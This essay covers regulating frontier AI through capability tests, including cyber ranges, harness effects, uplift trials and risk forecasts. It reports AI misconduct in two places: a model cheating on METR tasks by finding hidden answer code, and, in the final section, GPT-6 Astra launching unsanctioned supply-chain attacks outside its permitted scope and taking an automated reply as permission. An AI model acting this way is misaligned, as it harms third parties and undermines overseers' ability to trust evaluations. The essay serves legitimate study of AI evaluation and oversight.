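The Last Ones is UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network of roughly 20 machines. The model can use at most 100 million tokens per run. The table below includes counts from two UK AISI posts, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a run. Shortly before the May post, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The May post gives 3 of 10, with no explanation for the change.

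Counting only complete runs ignores how far a model got in the others. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. An authority that tracked steps could have seen Opus 4.6 getting closer to a full attack before it had completed a single run. But a model can also stall for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. The first Mythos version failed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range a month later.

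UK AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described the hardest so far, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

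| Model | Range | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
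| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Zero Energy resembles a real company more closely than The Last Ones does, but still differs considerably from one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the differences. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alarms. The testers had switched off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. The range also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. The models ran without their usual safeguards.

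The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets, better tools or human guidance might improve them. But the models' success rate could be lower from the planned starting point, because a mistake in the set-up gave them more initial access than the testers intended. The institute plans to correct the mistake and to test from both outside and inside the network.

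Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. An authority could reasonably use that judgement to restrict access and press companies to repair their systems, but it would need to know how large that share is to estimate the damage.

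### How much ten runs can show

The last column of the table gives the range of true success rates that fit each count reasonably well. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs might succeed in anywhere from 11% to 60% of runs in a very long series. The ranges for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both had a true rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

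Whether a rule applies can also depend on how the interval is calculated. The table uses the Wilson interval, which is common for small samples. The earlier figure of 26–88% for six successes in ten comes from the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method. A rule that applied whenever the lower end of the interval exceeded 30% would therefore cover the later Mythos version under the Wilson method but not under Clopper–Pearson.

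Suppose a rule covers any model that succeeds in at least half of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be covered by chance 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would be missed 17% of the time. With 100 runs, both error rates fall to about 3% or less. No practical number of runs would separate a model at 49% from one at 51%, but misclassifying either one does little harm because they are about equally dangerous.

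An authority could ask for stronger evidence by requiring the whole interval to lie above 50%. That takes at least 9 successes in 10 attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 80% would fall short in 62% of tests. If the authority instead put the burden of proof on the developer and required the whole interval to lie below 50%, any model with two or more successes would be covered. That includes every model in the table, even GPT-5.5 on its earlier count of 2 in 10.

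So an authority could not fairly enforce the simple rule using the results from The Last Ones, because chance might have decided which models the rule covered. Sampling error hardly matters on Zero Energy, where one generation of models always failed and the next always succeeded. A company would have a stronger case against that result if it pointed to the mistake in the set-up.

Showing that a model lacks an ability takes more runs than showing that it has one. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten runs, that chance drops below 5% only when p is above about 26%, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could still plausibly fail all ten. To rule out a success rate of 5% with the same confidence, testers need 59 failures in a row, or 93 runs in total if the model succeeds once. A 5% success rate matters because an attacker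 can try many targets, and against 14 similar networks it gives a better than even chance of at least one success.

These calculations account only for chance differences between runs on a single network. If a model breaks into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, it will probably do so again, but those runs are little evidence of how it would do on a network with a different design. To estimate that, an authority needs to test the model on many networks. For its collection of shorter cyber tasks, UK AISI repeatedly resamples both tasks and runs at random from its data, so the resulting interval also reflects the choice of tasks. The same calculation would be much less reliable with only a few large ranges.

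A rule also has to stop developers from reporting only their most favorable result. A developer whose model has a true success rate of 60% could run three sets of ten trials and submit the lowest score. There is a 42% chance that at least one set would have fewer than five successes. An authority could fix the number of runs in advance, require developers to report all of them, and specify how to treat a run that breaks down, as one of GPT-6 Astra's did.

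### The same model with different software

A model's test score depends on the test setting, which includes the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The effect can be large on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, reports two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra.

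Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% under a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The second harness also cost less to run, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Switching harnesses raised Astra's score more than raising its reasoning effort to the maximum did. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the second harness.

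OpenAI used the higher score in its launch announcement. News outlets, including TNW, then compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored under the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large gain. An authority could make the same mistake when comparing a new model's scores with those of an older model it considered safe.

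OpenAI had already found why the standard harness produced such low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff looked through GPT-5.6 Sol's games and noticed that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had good reason to look for the fault because it wanted a higher score. A developer has much less reason to tell testers that their set-up is holding its model back when a high score could delay a release. The model might also underperform deliberately.

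Testers should give every model the same harness when comparing models. When judging how dangerous a model is, they should use the best harness an attacker could plausibly build, because an attacker wouldn't choose one that makes the model forget its plans. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, and an official test could do the same.

Short access makes weak elicitation more likely. Outside evaluators have sometimes had about a week with a model before its release. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a tester with a single copy of the network could finish only three runs of that length in a week. Testers can solve that problem by running many copies at once if the developer supplies enough computing power. Finding faults in the harness is harder to speed up, because testers have to watch the model fail, guess why, change something and try again.

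### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tests models on software tasks and summarises the results as a time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep working. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours, at least when those tasks resemble METR's.

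METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways but couldn't settle on a figure, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
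| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two out of five) if testers exclude the attempts that involved cheating.

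Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a defect. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because testers don't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes data, and for GPT-5.6 Sol this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. As a result, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

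METR considered none of the three figures robust. If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would fall below it by the first method and above it by the other two. METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That judgement may well be sound, but the company under assessment supplied some of the decisive evidence, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

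How to treat cheating is even less obvious in a cyber test. A model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the assigned task but shown that it can break into a computer system. An authority would want to record that ability separately, as well as marking the run as a failure.

### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly everything right, so it can no longer show which model is more capable. METR's task collection is close to that point. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few results can greatly change the estimate for a strong model.

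UK AISI has the same trouble with its shorter cyber tasks, for which it also calculates time horizons. It requires 80% reliability and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon at all. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, and accepts that the figures understate what the newest ones can do. An authority could use these figures to track the speed of progress, but they would be a poor basis for deciding that a particular model is safe. The human times are also uncertain, because the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

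When scores on a benchmark are close to the maximum, they can hide a real difference between two models. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked alike partly because scores on many of the benchmarks used to compare them were near the maximum. Some early comparisons had also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview. Newer benchmarks showed that the stronger version was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws.

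Irregular, the security laboratory that tested GPT-6 Astra, used an older and a newer set of tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on the older set, which simulates network attacks, rose only from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra. The gap between the two models was much wider on the newer set, which keeps the normal defences of real systems in place, as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains.

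| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular predicted the difficulty levels, and the results don't match them closely. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A threshold such as "solves Hard challenges" would therefore depend on predictions that were wrong for both models.

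On Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, the two models scored almost the same, at 51% and 52%. This may be the most useful result for an authority, because none of UK AISI's ranges so far has had a security team to hide from. An average over all the tests would have hidden this result. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by the American research institute RAND, argues that cyber tests should include active defenders. Such tests would be harder to standardise, since the result would partly depend on the defenders' skill.

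### Gains after release

A test result can go out of date without any change to the model. Strands Agents, which makes a harness for AI agents, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95% after the model's release. The company's figure needs independent confirmation, but experiments by OpenAI and ARC Prize make a large gain plausible. A pre-deployment test with a weaker harness would not have detected such a gain.

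Developers also change their models, as Anthropic did between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The American AI Security Act's review of substantially modified models could cover such a change. It would probably not cover a better harness from another company, because the developer would not have changed the model. To cover both, a rule would need to require new tests at fixed intervals or whenever someone demonstrated a large gain with new tools.

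### What better testing would cost

A safety margin is the easiest remedy. An authority that considered a 60% success rate unacceptable, and thought that better software might triple a model's score, could act at 20%. With ten runs, that means acting after two successes. A model with a true rate of 60% would almost always trigger this rule, but one with a true rate of 10% would also trigger it 26% of the time. Such false alarms are tolerable if they only lead to more tests, but much harder to justify if they lead to a suspension, especially as the size of the margin is a guess about tools that don't exist yet. Even a threefold margin would not quite have covered the gain that Strands Agents claims for Opus 5.

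More runs would reduce the guesswork about luck, and they are cheap by the standards of frontier AI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run on its ranges costs roughly $85 for two Claude models, so 59 runs would cost about $5,000. Zero Energy cost a median of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, or roughly $10,000 and $25,000 for 59 runs. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed, those runs would take 105 days one after another, or between five and six days with 20 copies of the network.

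An authority could save time by testing in stages. It might start with ten runs, stop if the model always succeeds at the task or always fails a much easier version, and do 100 runs only if the first count is close to the threshold. It would have to set the stages in advance and account for checking the results more than once, because testers who can stop whenever they like the result will be wrong more often than the stated 5%.

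The larger demands are on people, time and security. A new range can take months to build and lose its value as a measure on first use, as Zero Energy did for the two Astra models. An authority would therefore always need to be preparing harder tests, and it would also have to contain the models it tests. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute added live monitoring and stricter limits on internet access before resuming most of its testing around 1 October. If a law required a test before every release, a pause like this would force the authority either to delay new models or to let them through untested.

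Agreed standards for elicitation would make scores easier to compare and to defend in court. A standard could set the token budget, the number of runs and how to treat cheating, and require testers to report results under both a common harness and the strongest one available. Developers would have to give testers the settings they use in their own products. OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for its Codex harness when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Running ARC-AGI-3 under both harnesses at the settings that gave Astra's best scores cost about $45,000, so the second test is affordable.

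However, a fixed standard would soon be out of date. If a regulator had written the original ARC-AGI-3 harness into law, testers might still be deleting the model's reasoning after every move. Developers could also train their models to do well on a published standard. The authority could revise the technical details every few months and keep the tasks secret while leaving the legal threshold unchanged, but each revision might change whether a model crosses that threshold. To keep scores comparable, testers would have to rerun some older models under the new rules, and developers would have to keep those models available.

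## Trials with people and the judgement of experts

Even a well-standardised score only describes how a model performs in a test. Calculating harm also requires a measure of uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of success. A randomised trial measures uplift directly. It assigns people at random to work with or without the model, so other differences between the groups should roughly even out. Authorities have to rely on expert judgement for the parts of an attack that nobody can safely try out.

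### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind in biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could use both the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone and without instructions on five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that simulates how a scientist reconstructs a virus. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

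The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of each group that finished the core sequence. Four people in the AI group finished it (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The numbers are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Other results favoured the AI group. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this type. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

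### Comparing the result with a threshold

The trial turned out to be too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 300 people in each group by the standard formula, about four times as many as took part. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no dangerous help. The result is not evidence that they gave such help either, because the interval includes 1, which means no effect.

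Whether the models crossed a threshold would depend on how an authority wrote the rule. Anterola and colleagues suggested that, for biological weapons, a one-in-ten chance of an uplift above 2 should be enough to cross it. Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to the published interval for a typical task gives a one-in-ten chance that the uplift exceeds about 2.1, so the models would cross the threshold. For the core sequence, the researchers estimated an uplift of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The same calculation gives about 1.9, so the models would not cross it. If the rule instead required 95% confidence that there was any uplift, the models would not cross the threshold on either estimate.

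Both estimates also cover only part of the path to an attack. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and the participants did not combine the tasks into one project. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's work on AI and biotechnology, says that testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of the process.

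### Different tasks, different uplift

Models of roughly the same generation gave novices far more help with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible.

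The size of that effect should be treated with some caution, because ten people did most of the question sets, switching between working with and without AI, and some participants already had experience of testing language models. Still, even the lower end of the interval is well above 2. If an authority set its threshold at doubling a novice's performance, these models would cross it on answers to biology problems, but the laboratory trial would not settle whether they cross it in laboratory work. The laboratory result is closer to what an attacker has to do, but an authority worried about planning and design could not dismiss the result on biology problems.

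Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. Uplift might therefore rise as people learn to use a model, even if the model stays the same. But using AI more is not enough by itself. In the laboratory trial, heavier users did no better at the one task for which the researchers checked. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

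RAND ran a cybersecurity trial for UK AISI with 157 participants, half of whom could use AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. The estimated effects of AI on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

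| Trial | Participants | Safeguards | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Filters off | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | On | Accuracy on biology problems | 4.16 times as high with AI |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | On | Finishing a simulated cyberattack | Up 18 points for novices on the easiest attack |

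Safeguards make the three results harder to compare. In the cyber trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests to get help. The result therefore reflects both the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. An authority deciding whether to restrict a hosted model needs a trial with safeguards on. For an open-weight model, the authority needs a trial with safeguards off, because RAND found that removing them from several capable open-weight models was trivial and cheap.

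### Trials that end after the models have changed

A careful trial takes longer than a developer's release schedule allows. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the trial, which cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Participants got newer models as they appeared, but they got Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. The results came out six months later, in February 2026.

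The cyber trial became outdated even faster. It ended in January 2026, and RAND published the results on 28 May. By then, Claude Mythos Preview had completed UK AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, without human help. The trial had measured how much models help a person to attack, but authorities now also had to consider a model that could carry out much of an attack alone.

How quickly a disappointing result goes out of date depends on what held the participants back. A better chatbot might make little difference if they mainly lacked practical skill, but it might remove the obstacle if the earlier chatbot misled them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate.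 This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but it does not establish that a novice with a 2026 model would finish the sequence, since the novice would still have to carry out correct advice by hand.

Inexperience may also be less of a barrier to misuse than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because 55% of the internet group finished one core task that the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. But very few finished all three core tasks.

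No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The newest evidence from people comes from smaller exercises, such as those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. A panel this small cannot support a numerical threshold, because one expert's opinion can change the result so much.

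In a second exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. This suggests the model can make up for some missing expertise, which is directly relevant to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. The company judged that the model did not reach that threshold. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed to the teams' performance.

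METR's post proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check the faster benchmark tests that developers run in between. Adding another model to a trial is cheap because most of the cost is fixed. If each trial took two months to analyse, the newest result would describe models tested two to eight months earlier. An authority could use these results to revise its threshold or tighten the conditions on hosted models. They would be much less useful for models with open weights, since a trial that found a danger after release would come too late.

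### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

No trial can measure how often someone would use a model to start an epidemic. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates of the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first in general and then assuming AI had reached certain abilities.

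The experts' median estimate of the chance was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. At a steady yearly rate, the increase is from one such epidemic in about 330 years to one in about 67, and from at least 300 expected deaths a year to at least 1,500.

The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% in a separate scenario with the same AI capability, but where frontier models had to have private weights and resist jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Restricting access to models and materials might therefore achieve most of the reduction in risk without withdrawing any model. However, the condition on private weights does not hold today, and RAND found that the open-weight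 models it tested were close to the frontier in ability.

AI had already met the virology condition. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team on the test in April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the forecast therefore implied a current risk of about 1.5%. But the institute surveyed 77 other forecasters after that date, and their median was again 0.3%. This shows no sign of a fivefold increase, although the comparison is rough because the participants were different and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage.

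One possible explanation is that forecasters asked to imagine a model that matches the best virologists also imagine that it has many other new abilities, and raise their estimate of the risk to account for all of them. When a model passes the test without those other abilities, they may think the pass matters less. An authority that had set its threshold at this test would have had to act against o3 in April 2025. The laboratory trial a few months later included o3 and found no clear increase in what novices could complete.

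### What forecasters made of the trial

In the second survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
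| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate estimates, though the groups were small and the differences between them are uncertain. In the first survey, experts had underestimated how soon a model would pass a hard test. This time they overestimated how much such models would help a beginner. An authority that asks experts to set a threshold should therefore check their record on questions with known answers.

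Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%, so a legal limit of 0.1% a year would have been far above some informed estimates and far below others. The range narrowed in the second round, after forecasters had seen the results and one another's answers. This may reflect better information, or people moving towards the group.

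Parry and colleagues also asked how the estimated risk of an outbreak would change if 25% of the AI group in a future trial finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift raised the estimated risk by a factor of about 2.3, which is what would happen if a third of the original risk grew in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same. That is plausible, since the forecast also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by people who are already skilled. An authority that multiplied the whole risk by five would get 1.5% instead of 0.7%.

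The authority could use this hypothetical result as a threshold and announce in advance that reaching it would trigger stricter access rules. A trial with about 75 people in each group would detect a difference between 5% in one group and 25% in the other more than nine times in ten, but it would be too small to detect a doubling reliably. The forecasters did not expect the hypothetical result soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

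Forecasts of an epidemic are much harder to check than forecasts of a trial's results. If the yearly risk were 1.5%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 86%, and if the risk were 0.3%, it would be 97%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore barely help to show which estimate was right.

### Researchers on red lines for automated research

For AI that automates AI research, there is no trial or past accident to start from. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. One question was whether there were any "red lines" for such research that nobody should cross, or that should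 lead to "a big response" from developers or governments.

Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. Both supporters and sceptics saw problems in making them work. Some doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Others worried that a line might be set so early that it blocked useful work, or too late to be of any use.

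The hardest problem was deciding what to measure. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, "an AI that improves itself without human control" describes the fear, but no tester could say exactly when a model had crossed that line. A red line such as "scores 80% on a set of debugging problems" is easy to check, but it covers only one part of research, and a developer could make the score a worse measure of the danger by training for the test. In the virology test, o3 likewise crossed a clear line without an obvious change in the risk it was meant to indicate.

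An authority can reduce this problem by using several measures and treating a crossed threshold as a reason to investigate. This loses some of the certainty of a fixed threshold, because officials must decide what the combined evidence means. Many of the researchers leaned towards getting more information first. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. Reporting would also cover models that a release test would miss, which matters because 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

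The study is a better source of arguments than of percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have had stronger views than those who did not. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations. One researcher identified the themes alone, and Anthropic's model Claude helped to sort the participants' positions. The researchers did not measure whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The interviews took place before the advances of 2026.

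### What opinion can settle

Surveys with specific enough questions could help an authority decide how much risk to accept, because the public would bear that risk. The question "Should the government test AI models before release?" measures support for testing without specifying any harm, delay or cost, so even a large majority in favour would not show where to set a threshold. The red-lines question has a similar weakness, because someone who wants "a big response" might mean an inspection or a complete ban.

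A more useful question would ask whether people would accept a rise from one large epidemic in 330 years to one in 67 years in return for faster medical research, and whether they would change their minds if safeguards reduced the rate to one in 250 years. The answers could help set the limit on harm, but they could not show whether a particular model exceeds it, because the public knows no more about that than the testers do. Experts can estimate the probability of harm, but their knowledge of viruses gives them no special right to decide how much danger other people should accept.

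Suppose the public set a limit of 0.5% a year for the total risk of a human-caused epidemic. If an AI model let half of non-experts make a flu virus, the median forecasts put that risk at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. This would support releasing the model only with safeguards. If the limit were 0.35%, the same forecasts would rule out release even with safeguards, although no test, trial or survey can distinguish a risk of 0.35% from one of 0.4%.

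## Tests of how a model behaves, and whether it knows it is tested

Uplift trials and epidemic forecasts mostly concern people who misuse a model. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, by exceeding its instructions while it works on an ordinary task. Testers check for this with a conduct test, a scenario that gives the model a task and a chance to break a rule, for example by attacking a system outside its assignment, cheating, or reporting work it has not done. They run the scenario many times, and people or other AI models read the records and count the runs in which the model broke the rule.

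### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that UK AISI ran on Astra before its release. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that the target uses. The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. The tested model had to break into a machine on a private network. It usually began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and it seemed to have internet access by accident. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet.

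The test was a simulation in which another AI model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, wrote the responses of every computer and person that Astra dealt with. In a typical attack, which nobody had suggested, Astra identified an open-source program that the target used, wrote malicious code for it, created an account under a false identity and submitted the code to the program's maintainer.

GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Astra's runs often ended while it was still trying to create an account, so a longer test might have produced a higher rate.

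### What the test conditions do to the result

UK AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking, so the 29.2% rate describes the model, not the product the public can use. If the classifiers stopped a hypothetical 95% of these attacks, the rate would fall to about 1.5%. An authority deciding on a public release would need a second test with the classifiers on. The rate without them still matters because developers switch them off for some of their own tests.

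The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks from Astra in early testing, it delivered malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," it did so in 4 of 49. Clear instructions would apparently prevent most of these attacks, and an authority could easily require them. But the four later attacks are harder to excuse than the original 26 because the instructions explicitly prohibited them.

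Astra also asked for permission in 82% of the runs in those ten scenarios. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The reply was arguably misleading, although it is standard in tests of this kind. Astra sometimes went ahead even after writing in its reasoning that the message was probably automated, and sometimes attacked without asking.

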